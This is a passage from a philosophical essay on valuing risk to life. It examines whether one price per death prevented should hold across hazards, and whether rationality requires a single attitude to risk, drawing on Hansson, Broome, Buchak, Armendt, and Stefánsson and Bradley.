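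Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that such a person will choose a dominated combination from some pair of gambles unless she has constant absolute risk aversion. This kind of risk aversion means that her willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has, so she can judge each gamble without considering the others.

A shared price per death works similarly for trains and buses. The railway office doesn't have to know how much the bus office is spending, or on what, as long as both stop when preventing another death would cost more than that price. This may be the most practical argument for a uniform price, since it lets officials who never meet avoid waste. But the experiment doesn't show how often real safety officials go wrong, because it tested individuals gambling for themselves.

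### What the argument assumes

The case for a single price assumes that all deaths are equally bad, that money can move from one hazard to another, that one agent makes the decisions, and that the changes in risk are small.

Switching to the better plan would let the official who prevented 26 deaths for 470 prevent five more deaths on the buses but four fewer on the trains. If a train death were 1.5 times as bad as a bus death, those four train deaths would be as bad as six bus deaths and would outweigh the five prevented. Her original plan would then be dominated only if the 10 saved by switching made up the difference. To defend her plan, she would need a reason to think train deaths are worse, and saying that the railways have always spent more would not be enough. The next section examines the reasons people give.

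She can't settle the matter by citing the single value of a statistical life (VSL) that economists publish. Many economists estimate it from how much more employers pay for more dangerous but otherwise similar jobs. Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, points out that this calculation treats deaths as differing only in their probability, regardless of whether a worker dies slowly of an illness or quickly in an accident. The estimate therefore can't show that people value preventing all deaths equally, because the economists assumed that when they calculated it.

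An official who pays the same price to prevent each death cannot also pay the same price for each year of life saved, because some people have more years left than others. At $5 million per death, she pays $125,000 per year of life for someone with 40 years left and $1 million per year for someone with five. Tengs counts years of life. Heinzerling objects that this puts the old and the sick behind the young and healthy, and she is right that no scientific finding can decide whether policy should do that.

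Money is harder to move between programs in practice than in the table. The owners of the phosphorus plants were spending their own money, so if EPA had dropped the rule, they would have kept it and no more newborns would have had blood tests. The government could have taxed the owners to pay for the tests, but it could also have taxed anyone else. Heinzerling asks why the search for wasted money should be confined to programs that save lives, when the same government pays for weapons and subsidizes mining. This is a good objection to the rhetoric about statistical murder, but a weaker one to the single price itself, since an official who can loosen one rule and tighten another may still get more safety for the same total cost, even if different people pay.

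A bigger difficulty appears when we drop the assumption that one agent decides. Suppose that train passengers would pay up to 100 for each death prevented among them, and bus passengers, who are poorer, would pay up to 25. If each group pays for its own safety through fares, the plan with unequal prices gives each group what it wants. The plan that looked better would save train passengers 180, but they would lose safety that they value at 400. Bus passengers would pay 170 more for safety that they value at 125. Fewer people would die and the total cost would be lower, but both groups would be worse off by their own valuations.

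In this case, the charge of waste comes from adding up deaths and money across people who never agreed to pool them. Hansson had already objected to such sums, and in *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis* (2006) he adds that modern welfare economists do not require anyone to accept a loss for the sake of larger benefits to others.

The argument for a single price is strong for a government dividing its own budget, but weak as a criticism of two groups who pay for their own safety. If the treasury pays for safety out of general taxation, neither group is buying its own, and an official who spends four times as much to prevent a death on the trains as on the buses gives the better-off train passengers more of everyone's taxes. She can't justify this by saying that bus passengers would rather keep their money, because she isn't offering it to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser's test is what people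 of equal wealth would agree to before learning who would be in danger, and for public money it supports a single price.

Grüne-Yanoff says that a VSL also applies only to small changes in low risks, because people facing near-certain death may refuse any payment to accept the risk. Large programs are also subject to the high-payment effect from the previous section, because they leave taxpayers poorer. A government that spent a tenth of national income on safety should expect the price it is willing to pay to prevent each death to fall as its spending rose, but it could still keep that price equal across hazards at each level of spending.

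### Hansson's fifth myth

Hansson calls the demand for common standards in all sectors the "technocratic dream", the fifth of his seven myths. Under such standards, analysts would assess breast screening, railways, workplaces and chemicals by one method and then divide the money to minimize the total risk. Hansson objects that safety is never a separate part of these activities. Traffic safety depends on how planners lay out towns, workplace safety is connected to labour law, and breast screening has social and psychological effects. He says a single calculation leaves out each sector's concerns and way of making decisions, and is incompatible with democracy as we know it.

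Much of this is compatible with paying the same price to prevent each death. If a screening program frightens thousands of healthy women, an official can count their fear against the program and still pay the same for each death it prevents. Two programs with the same cost per death prevented may therefore deserve different decisions. Hansson's examples show that deaths aren't the only thing that matters in a sector, but not that a death matters more in one sector than in another. They are a good reason not to rank programs by cost per death prevented alone, or by cost per year of life alone, as Tengs and Graham did.

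His point about democracy is harder to answer. Suppose a trade union and an employer negotiate a safety rule that costs ten times as much per death prevented as a road barrier. The union's members may value having had a say, and an analyst who overrules them in the name of efficiency takes that away. A parliament can also choose to let sectors run their own affairs. The best reply is that a parliament can also choose a common price, and that its decisions imply a price whether or not it names one. Elvik makes this point about pollution limits, where any limit implies a trade-off between clean air and other goods. Naming the price lets voters see how many more people die because each sector sets its own rules, and they may decide that the sectors' independence is worth those deaths.

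Norway's government has treated the question as open. According to its report *Valuation of life and health*, the health directorate recommended in 2007 that officials broadly use a value of a statistical life (VSL) when assessing health effects across sectors. The government then asked a committee how much weight such common standards should carry, including within the health service.

### Mishan's doubts

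In *Consistency in the Valuation of Life: A Wild Goose Chase?*, the economist Mishan (1985) starts from the principle that each person decides what a change in her own risk is worth to her. He criticizes other economists who claim to accept this principle but derive the value of a life from a person's earnings or spending. He argues that economic theory can't determine whether people will pay more or less for safety as they age, and that only investigation can settle the question.

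The amounts people would pay may also be inconsistent. Mishan suggests that someone who would pay at most $100 to insure her house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire would pay more than $10 to insure it against a 1 in 10,000 chance. If she would pay $12, then ten successive cuts of 1 in 10,000 are worth $120 to her, while a single cut of 1 in 1,000 is worth $100. If she valued cuts in her chance of death the same way, her VSL would depend on how an interviewer divided up the risk.

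Mishan treats this as irrationality, and suggests that economists ask about larger changes in risk until the answers become proportional. Even if they never do, the official with the trains and buses still has a reason to use one price, because the proof that a single price avoids waste doesn't depend on where the price came from. Whether a parliament picked the price or she averaged inconsistent survey answers, she would still prevent as many deaths as anyone could for the money she spent.

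Mishan has another doubt, which this reply doesn't address. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 may mean that the number of deaths varies unpredictably around an average, or that exactly one person in every thousand dies each year. It may also mean that, in a region of a thousand towns with 10,000 people each, one whole town is destroyed in an average year. Each resident's chance of dying and the expected number of deaths are the same in all three cases, but Mishan says that people will not in general be indifferent between them. Someone who would pay more to save the town than to save 10,000 scattered people cares how deaths are grouped, and a price per death leaves that out. The official could pay 60 per death on both trains and buses, and then pay extra on either to prevent a crash that would kill everyone on board.

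## When two equal chances of death may be valued differently

The argument for a single price assumes that one death is as bad as another, and people who pay unequal prices for safety often deny this. Suppose a homeowner would pay up to $300 for a water filter that cuts his chance of dying of cancer by 1 in 100,000, but at most $100 for better brakes that cut his chance of dying in a crash by the same amount. If a critic objects that he would pay three times as much for the same benefit, he can reply that the benefits differ because dying of cancer is worse than dying in a crash.

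If the homeowner really does mind the cancer risk more than the crash risk, nobody can use him as a money pump. Suppose a trader gives him $110 to take on an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash, then charges him $290 to remove an equal chance of dying of cancer. He accepts both trades, which leave him $180 poorer and just as likely to die as before. To repeat the trades, the trader must first return him to his original risks. The homeowner would pay at most $100 to get rid of the extra crash risk and would want at least $300 to take the cancer risk back, so the trader would have to give him at least $200 and would lose at least $20 overall.

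In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. So if the homeowner cares how he dies, the two trades gave him a different outcome, which he wanted, but otherwise he paid $180 for nothing.

### Redescribing the outcomes

But anyone accused of inconsistency can give the homeowner's answer. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with a man called Maurice, whose case Filipović examines at length in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home is cowardly when he could be climbing.

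Maurice's preferences form a cycle, yet they make sense. The usual solution is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. He then prefers staying at home without cowardice, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward, and this ranking has no cycle.

Filipović's other character, Herb, buys shares in car makers and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb seems confused, but he can make his preferences consistent in the same way, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as separate options. He then ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

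Any cycle of preferences can be excused this way, so transitivity forbids nothing unless there is some limit on how options may be redescribed. Unequal prices are just as easy to excuse. A man who pays $300 for a filter on Monday and refuses an identical one at $100 on Tuesday could say that he especially minds the cancers that a Monday filter prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that, without such a limit, expected utility theory would be useless as a standard because no one could fail to meet it.

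### Broome's answer and the Humean reply

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Where there is no justifier, rationality requires indifference. Gustafsson's rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same, described in the first section, has the same effect. Broome ties justifiers to goodness. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, and Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. Months of pain make a death worse, so the homeowner also has a justifier, but the man with the Monday filter doesn't.

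The proposal conflicts with moderate Humeanism, a popular view on which no preference is irrational by itself and rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other. Under Broome's principle, special concern about Monday's cancers is irrational however well it fits with the man's other preferences. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Broome's argument that Humeans must either accept that rationality sometimes requires indifference, which means giving up Humeanism, or let people redescribe outcomes as they like, which makes the consistency requirements empty.

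James Dreier replied for the Humeans in 1996 that redescription commits Maurice to further preferences, including some that he could never act on. If Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, he has to rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He will never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would still prefer mountaineering, or if he had simply never noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. Transitivity therefore still rules out some sets of preferences, and Maurice's own preferences determine whether he violates it, without any theory of which outcomes are good.

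Philip Pettit had taken a different approach in 1991, arguing that people want things because of their properties, and that one prospect can have both properties a person wants and properties he doesn't. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, which he doesn't want to do. Pettit concludes that decision theory alone can't determine when two outcomes are the same, and that we must also rely on our everyday understanding of what motivates people. This is more an admission that the theory is incomplete than a defence of Humeanism. But it gives the homeowner a way to proceed, by saying what he minds about cancer.

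Both sides have trouble with particular cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling is a justifier depends on whether it makes the evening worse, which is hard to judge without first deciding whether he is right to care. The same disagreement arises over whether dread of a hazard, or its unfamiliarity, is a good reason to pay more to avoid it. Filipović objects to Dreier that Herb could have all the imaginary preferences the test requires and still have cyclical preferences. Mamou adds a case that the test wrongly rejects. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but only because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She needn't prefer any kind of evening at home to mountaineering, and her preferences seem as sensible as his.

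Filipović concludes that philosophers should stop redescribing outcomes so finely and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains of life but not in others. That seems premature for hazards. Maurice and Herb have three options each, and it is easy to invent a feature that explains three choices. It is much harder to do this for a person who buys protection from twenty hazards. Many of those hazards involve pain, consent or unfairly shared benefits, so her choices about one are evidence of what she cares about in another.

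### The manner of death

Someone who dies of cancer is usually ill for months or years first, and someone who dies in a crash usually isn't. The homeowner can reasonably care about this, but his prices imply a view about how bad the illness is. His $100 for the brakes values his death in a crash at $10 million, and his $300 for the filter values his death from cancer at $30 million. If he treats the harm of a fatal cancer as the sum of an illness and a death, the illness accounts for the other $20 million, which means he considers it twice as bad as dying.

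Perhaps he does. If so, he should also pay about $200 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally bad illness from which he would recover. If he would pay only $20, the illness explains a tenth of the gap between his two prices, and he needs another reason for the rest.

Timing makes the higher price for the filter harder to justify. Bad brakes may kill him this year, but contaminated water may take twenty years to do so. If he has 40 years left and values each year equally, the cancer takes 20 years of life from him and the crash would take 40. The years the filter saves are therefore worth only $50 to him, and avoiding the illness itself must be worth the other $250. Paying more to prevent cancer is therefore coherent, but a person who considers only the years lost should pay less to prevent a cancer than a crash.

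Wage-based estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) treat all deaths alike, as Grüne-Yanoff pointed out, but researchers can use surveys to ask people directly how much they care about the manner of death. *Are all lives of equal value?* (Ramsberg 1999) reports a Swedish survey, carried out by Ramsberg and Lennart Sjöberg, in which the median respondent accepted measures whose cost per life saved varied by a factor of 97. Earlier surveys had found support for much less variation. Ramsberg and Sjöberg suspect that those surveys made respondents think more about cost than people do in real life.

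But their own survey is weak evidence that people want to pay 97 times as much to prevent some deaths as others. Neither the cost of a measure nor the number of lives it would save significantly predicted people's attitudes to it. Their attitudes depended more on how large they thought the hazard's consequences were. Respondents who took little notice of cost had approved of measures whose prices happened to differ enormously, without choosing a price for each kind of death.

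### Consent

People often say that they object to a chemical plant but not to skiing because they choose to ski. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), tried to measure how much this matters. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths through trial and error, so he could infer from past accidents what risks people accept. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

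Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, describe this method as extracting preferences from past decisions and using them to describe a norm. Both steps are doubtful. People may have lived with a risk because they didn't know about it or couldn't prevent it, and even a risk they knowingly accepted may have been too high. Starr himself warned that authorities or dogma can affect which involuntary risks the public accepts, and gave war as an example.

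In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed people instead of inferring their preferences from statistics. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants saw little systematic relationship between the existing risks and the benefits, and generally thought the existing risks were too high. If the public shared these views, society had not reached the acceptable balance that Starr assumed. But 76 members of one organization are a poor sample of the public, and survey answers may not match what people would give up for more safety.

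The acceptability of voluntary and involuntary risks may also differ even if nobody cares about consent for its own sake, because people can decline a voluntary risk that isn't worth it to them. Suppose that 1,000 people each want $10 for every one-in-a-million chance of death, and that a day of some sport adds 5 in a million, so each would want at least $50 worth of enjoyment from it. The day is worth $80 to 200 of them and $10 to the other 800. If they are free to choose, only the 200 go, and they gain $30 each, or $6,000 in total. If somebody makes them all go, the 200 still gain $6,000, but the 800 lose $32,000. The risk is therefore acceptable when people choose it but not when someone imposes it on all of them, even though everybody's exchange rate between money and risk stays the same.

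Someone who does care about consent for its own sake may hold either of two views, and they lead to different prices. She may think that being overruled is bad whether or not anyone dies. She might then want $100 for any imposed risk, plus her usual $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death. For an imposed risk of 1 in a million she wants $110, which is 11 times what she would want if she had chosen it, but for 20 in a million she wants $300, only one and a half times as much. If she instead thinks that death from an imposed risk is a worse death, she might want $15 for each one-in-a-million chance, which also comes to $300 for 20 in a million. If the plant then halves its risk to 10 in a million, she wants $200 on the first view and $150 on the second.

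The first interpretation seems closer to what most people mean when they complain that nobody asked them. If so, consent is a poor reason to multiply the value of a statistical life by a fixed number, because the multiplier would have to be very large for small risks and close to one for large ones.

Ramsberg and John Graham asked which differences in spending per life saved people would agree to if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. They found compelling reasons to adjust spending for length and quality of life and for productivity, but no good reason to spend more on victims who can be identified in advance. They were less sure about voluntariness, which is understandable because few risks are entirely voluntary or entirely imposed. A commuter who chooses to drive, for example, has no control over how fast other people drive.

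### Who takes the risk and who benefits

When a person decides about her own life, the highest chance of death she will accept depends on whether she benefits, and without a benefit it is zero. The case is harder when an official has to decide whether some people may endanger others.

Hansson proposes a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which strong enough reasons can override. Ordinary risk analysis requires a factory to show that its total benefits exceed its total harms, whereas Hansson would require it to show why Ms Smith, who lives next door, should be exposed. He finds it odd that economists refuse to take goods from the rich and give them to her if the rich object, while risk analysts let the same rich people endanger her against her will if they gain enough from it.

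Suppose that 1,000 neighbours each face an extra 20 in a million chance of death from the factory, and that each wants $10 in compensation per millionth. The harm comes to $200 each, or $200,000 in total. If everyone else gains $1 million in total, a cost-benefit analyst approves the factory. The owners could pay each neighbour $300, which would make all the neighbours better off and still leave $700,000 for everyone else. Exposure to the risk would then be in Ms Smith's own interest, and Hansson could accept it. He would object if the owners kept the money, but the analyst's total is the same either way, because the neighbours gain from the payment exactly what the owners lose.

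Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that such a right gives each holder too much power. If one neighbour wants $2 million, the factory can't open, even though the other 999 would accept $300. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk, and no driver can ask them all for permission. If governments instead approve every project whose total benefits exceed its total harms, each person will lose from some projects and gain from others, but nearly everyone may gain more than they lose over a lifetime.

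Hansson's proposal can accommodate some of this. Ms Smith is better off in a town with ambulances, buses and delivery vans than in a town without traffic, so it is in her own interest to let other people drive. The reply that people gain over a lifetime also depends on losses being spread around. It works well for roads, which nearly everybody uses, but badly for a neighbourhood that gets the factory, then the waste dump, and then the motorway, because its residents lose each time and the people who gain live somewhere else.

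An official who agrees with Hansson may therefore spend more to protect people who don't benefit from a hazard than people who do. She will prevent fewer deaths with the same budget, but her preferences can be coherent, since she cares about who bears a risk as well as how many people die.

### The same-feature test

Someone may tolerate one hazard and not another because they differ in pain, consent or how fairly the benefits are shared. We can check whether this is her real reason by looking at her other choices. Her different tolerances are coherent if the feature she cites always moves her tolerance in the same direction when everything else she cares about is equal.

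The proviso matters because one feature of a death can outweigh another. Someone who pays extra to avoid a painful death may still pay less to prevent a painful disease at 90 than a painless accident at 30, because the accident would take far more years from her. A fair test compares hazards that are alike in other respects, or has her imagine that they are, as Dreier does with Maurice. The direction of her preference also matters more in this test than its size, since a long illness may be much worse than a short one.

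The homeowner passes if he pays more to avoid long illnesses in general. Suppose he would pay $250 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying slowly of a lung disease caused by asbestos, but only $100 to remove an equal chance of dying in a fall. He would also pay about $200 to remove the same chance of a terrible illness that he would survive. If he learned that he would die next year whatever he did, he would choose a crash over cancer. His neighbour may think he worries too much about being ill, but that is a criticism of his values. His prices for the filter, the brakes and everything else are consistent with one another.

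Suppose a woman wants the council to bury a power line near her house. She wants $50 for each one-in-a-million chance of death that the line adds, and says this is because nobody asked her about it. But she wants only her usual $10 for the same chance of death from the traffic outside her door, and nobody asked her about that either. So far she fails the test. She might answer that she benefits from the road because she drives on it. That is a different reason, which she must also apply consistently. She benefits from electricity too, so it doesn't justify treating the power line as worse.

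She could keep looking until she found a feature unique to power lines, such as the hum. A feature that occurs in only one hazard can't fail the test, which is why the name of a hazard doesn't count as a feature of it. If she cites the hum, we can ask whether she would pay five times as much for protection from a humming refrigerator that was equally likely to kill her. If she says yes, we have no further objection based on consistency alone, and anyone who still thinks her unreasonable must argue, as Broome does, that a hum can't make a death five times as bad.

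Real disputes can look like hers. Ramsberg surveyed people living under a power line in Stockholm that the local government had decided to remove after pressure from residents and an interest group. The more politically active residents were less willing to give up the qualities they valued in a safety measure to save more lives, but only when the measure concerned the hazard they were campaigning about. If their reason had been, say, that the risk was involuntary, they should have been equally unwilling for other involuntary hazards. The survey can't show that any particular resident was incoherent, because it compared groups and the hazards may have differed in other ways. But a campaigner who says she objects to imposed risks, and objects to only one of them, should either put the same extra weight on avoiding the others or give a different reason for removing the line.

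## Whether one attitude to risk must govern every domain

A person may also treat two hazards differently because she is more cautious in one part of her life than in another. For example, the commuter in the first section was willing to gamble with money but not with years of her life. Expected utility theory allows this within limits.

### Money and years in one utility function

Suppose the commuter has only four years to live, and that her utility depends on how much extra money she gets (m, in millions of dollars) and how many years she has left (h):

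u(m, h) = m + √h

Suppose a woman has four years left to live. Every extra dollar is worth the same to her, so she is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a coin toss for $2 million or nothing. Extra years are worth less to her the more of them she has, and her utility is the square root of her remaining years. Five more years for certain would give her a utility of √9, or 3. A coin toss for twelve more years or none would give her √16 or √4, which also average 3. The toss adds six years on average, so she would give up an average of one year to avoid gambling with her life, but she wouldn't give up any money to avoid gambling with money. Someone whose utility curved more sharply for money than for years would be more cautious with money.

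Because one function covers both goods, it also assigns a value to gambles that mix them. If a coin toss gives her $3 million on heads and twelve more years on tails, it is worth (5 + 4)/2, or 4.5, the same as a sure $1.5 million and five more years.

Under this function, her willingness to gamble with money doesn't depend on how long she has left to live, a property decision analysts call risk independence. Real people's preferences may not have this property. A man with a month to live might gamble savings he would have protected at 30. Expected utility theory permits that too, provided that a single utility function covers every combination of money and years of life.

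But the theory does restrict her. She is indifferent between $1 million and five more years, and between $2 million and twelve more years. By the independence axiom, swapping a prize in a gamble for an equally good one doesn't change the gamble's value, so the coin toss for $2 million and the coin toss for twelve years must be equally good. Her caution about years therefore follows from her caution about money and the rates at which she trades money for years. If she kept the same rates but preferred three certain years to the toss for twelve, no utility function would fit her choices.

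The economists Dillenberger and Lu call someone more "pure risk averse" in one domain than another if she is more averse to risk in the first, even when the prizes in both are ones she likes equally when they are certain. Their model follows expected utility theory within each domain but lets risk attitudes differ between domains, which they infer from the person's choices. The model doesn't establish that such a person is rational, and most of the debate about whether she is has centred on a different theory.

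### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she describes Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, and Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is true only of Alice.

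Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives Bob a risk function, r, as well as utilities and probabilities. If a gamble gives him x₂ with probability p and otherwise something worse, x₁, its value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

He starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). The function r satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each extra dollar is worth the same to him, the coin toss for $100 is worth 0.5² × 100, or $25.

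With more outcomes he repeats the step, weighting each improvement by r of the probability of getting at least that much. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. With r(p) = p², its value is

1 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 2 = 1.375

so he would pay about $1.38 for a gamble that pays $2 on average.

A pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais gives one reason to take Buchak's theory seriously. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each side, so these preferences violate independence, and no utilities can make them fit expected utility theory. They fit Buchak's theory if, for example,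 r(p) = p² and the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing are 2, 1 and 0. The 10% chance of $5 million then has a value of 0.02, compared with 0.0121 for the 11% chance of $1 million, and the sure $1 million has a value of 1, compared with 0.9901 for the gamble.

Another reason is Matthew Rabin's theorem about small bets. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich she was. If she follows expected utility theory, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that timid, so it seems a curved utility function can't explain ordinary caution about small bets. The philosopher Brad Armendt objects in *On Risk and Rationality* that he might refuse the $110 bet now but would take it if he were $100,000 richer, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to him.

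The risk function lowers the probability ceilings, but they still differ between hazards. Suppose a patient has one year left, and an operation would give her twenty if she survived it. If p is the chance that it kills her, she should have the operation when r(1 − p) × 20 is more than 1. With r(p) = p², her ceiling is 78%, compared with 95% without risk weighting. Her ceiling for a walk in the hills falls by half, to about 1.4 in a million. She had the same ceilings earlier, when the value of a life grew with the square root of its length. Someone who saw only her choices about gambles between living and dying couldn't tell whether her caution came from her utilities or from her risk function.

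The risk function r(p) = p² also fails to justify paying more to remove the last bullet from a revolver than to remove one of four. Under this function, removing the last bullet is worth giving up 31% of the utility of being alive with one's present wealth, while removing one of four is worth giving up 56%. To justify paying more for the last bullet, the function would have to rise much more steeply just before certainty.

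### Why one function for each person?

Buchak's theory lets people have different risk functions but gives each person only one. In her account, an agent decides how far he is "generally willing" to risk something worse for a chance of something better. If his preferences satisfy her axioms, her theorem yields a unique risk function for him, which applies to every gamble he faces.

Armendt asks what justifies requiring the same attitude to risk in every domain. He compares the requirement to an imaginary traffic law in California that lets drivers deviate from the posted speed limit in any way they like, as long as they deviate in the same way every time. This law is more lenient than the one he imagines for Ohio, where drivers must obey the limit, but it is hard to see why it should require consistency.

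He then offers two gambles with prizes measured in utility. One wins or loses 10 units, and winning is worth about as much as an unexpected $100. The other wins or loses a billion units, and losing is something like slow death by torture. Someone with r(p) = p² accepts either gamble when r(p) exceeds one half, which requires a chance of winning above about 71%. With this r, she cannot demand a 99% chance for the second gamble while accepting 71% for the first. The curve of her utility function can't justify the difference, because the prizes are already measured in utility.

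Gains and losses raise the same difficulty. Armendt notes that people prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. If each dollar has the same value, the first choice requires r(1/2) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51. Armendt doesn't claim that this pattern is rational, but he thinks someone could reasonably treat gains and losses differently, since every strategy has a starting point.

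Armendt reports that Buchak's book traces the single risk function to her comparability axiom, which requires agents to be able to compare any two gambles. She asks what would explain using different norms in two domains if gambles in them were comparable. Armendt replies that comparability doesn't seem to be the only source of the single function, and that one norm could permit different degrees of caution in different regions. He seems right that the axiom alone doesn't settle the matter, but there is a more direct argument against having a different function for each kind of good.

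### A separate function for money and for health

Suppose the commuter, who still has four years to live and the utility function above, uses r(p) = p for money and r(p) = p² for years of life. A coin toss would give her $2 million on heads or five more years on tails. These outcomes have utilities of 4 and 3, so the toss is worth 3 + r(1/2), which is 3.5 with her function for money and 3.25 with her function for years. She has no more reason to use one function than the other, so the gamble has no value until she adopts a third rule for mixed prizes.

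She also values the same gamble differently depending on how she describes it. Suppose a lottery ticket gives her an even chance of $1 million, which she would spend on a treatment that adds five years to her life. She values the ticket at $500,000 when she thinks of it as a gamble for money, but at only $250,000 when she thinks of it as a gamble for years. A trader who gets her to think about the treatment can buy the ticket for $300,000. If he then gets her to think about the cash, he can sell it back for $450,000, leaving her with the same ticket and $150,000 less.

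Most money prizes are like this ticket, because people want money for what they can do with it. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak reports a related objection to her theory from Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. They argue that money is really a gamble over further outcomes.

The commuter could avoid the trader by always classifying a gamble by what she finally gets from it, but she could still make herself worse off by exchanging a gamble purely about years for one purely about money. Suppose she holds a coin toss for twelve more years or none, which is worth 2.5 to her under her function for years. Someone offers, for $400,000, to replace it with a toss of the same coin for $2 million or nothing. After the fee, the new toss is worth 2.6 to her, so she accepts. If the coin lands heads, she gets a net $1.6 million instead of twelve years that she values at $2 million. If it lands tails,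 she loses $400,000 that she would otherwise have kept. Either way, she would have preferred the result of her original gamble.

Her choice is dominated according to her own ranking of money and years. Anyone who fits Dillenberger and Lu's definition is vulnerable to such an offer, provided that a small enough fee doesn't change which gamble she prefers. Someone with a single risk function isn't vulnerable, because she always values gambles equally when they have the same probabilities of the same utilities. This vulnerability is a reason not to be more cautious about one kind of good than another when their utilities are equal, which answers part of Armendt's question.

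The commuter's case doesn't give a reason to treat large and small stakes alike. The prizes in Armendt's two gambles have different utilities, so nobody can swap the prizes of one for equally good prizes in the other. A person could become more cautious whenever the stakes were high, in both money and health, without taking the offer that the commuter accepted.

The argument also assumes that she knows how much money is as good as twelve years of life. Some people say they can't compare the two at all, and the next section discusses whether they may say so.

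### Wanting chances to be a certain way

The commuter might defend the swap by saying that she hates gambling with her life and so values twelve years won on a coin toss less than twelve years she was certain to have. Stefánsson and Bradley's *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019) develops a theory that could support her.

Stefánsson and Bradley think that attitudes to risk are desires about chances. On this view, people care both about which outcomes they get and about what chance they had of getting them. They illustrate this with two people who value money in the same way. Ann would pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, but Bob would pay at most $3. Buchak would give Bob a risk function with r(1/2) = 0.3, and she insists that a risk function is neither a belief nor a desire, because it measures how a person structures the pursuit of their aims. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to understand,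 because Bob turns down bets and hedges the ones he has, so he is trying to make the world fit his attitude to risk, as people do with desires.

A person's desires for chances of one good can differ from her desires for chances of another. Stefánsson and Bradley say that a professional gambler who cares only about his average winnings at the casino may be extremely averse to risking his health. Their account also covers gambles that mix goods, because a single function gives a value to every combination of outcomes and chances. The commuter can have a view about how much she wants the coin toss between $2 million and five years without needing a third rule.

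Under their theory, she must also accept that having gambled with her life can itself be bad for her. A gamble's value is still the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, but each outcome now includes the chance she had of it. If she didn't dislike gambling with her life, the toss for twelve years would be worth 3 to her. If it is worth only 2.5, having taken the risk must make her worse off by 0.5 on average, which is as bad for her as losing $500,000. If she is that much worse off whether she wins or loses, she was right to pay for the swap, because each result of the money gamble is then better than the matching result of the gamble with years. If she minds having taken the risk only when she loses, it must then be as bad for her as losing $1 million.

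We can ask her whether that is true. If after heads she would simply be delighted to have her twelve years, without caring what the odds were, and after tails she would mourn only the lost years, then a desire about chances can't explain why she paid $400,000 to avoid the toss. This resembles the test for people who redescribe outcomes to excuse their preferences, and it identifies those who don't really care about the feature they cite.

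Someone whose preferences follow the standard theory cares about chances only as a means to prizes, an attitude Stefánsson and Bradley call chance neutrality. They argue that rationality doesn't require it, because forbidding people to care about the chance of something once it has happened restricts what they may value rather than how their values fit together. That seems right. A man who drove home drunk and arrived safely can sensibly and consistently wish that he hadn't endangered his children.

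Whether rationality requires the same attitude to risk in every domain depends partly on what a risk attitude is. If it is a strategy for getting whatever one wants, as Buchak thinks, having one strategy for money and another for health is odd when one wants them equally. If it is a desire, it can vary between domains like other desires, though the person must be willing to accept everything the desire implies.

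### Many small gambles

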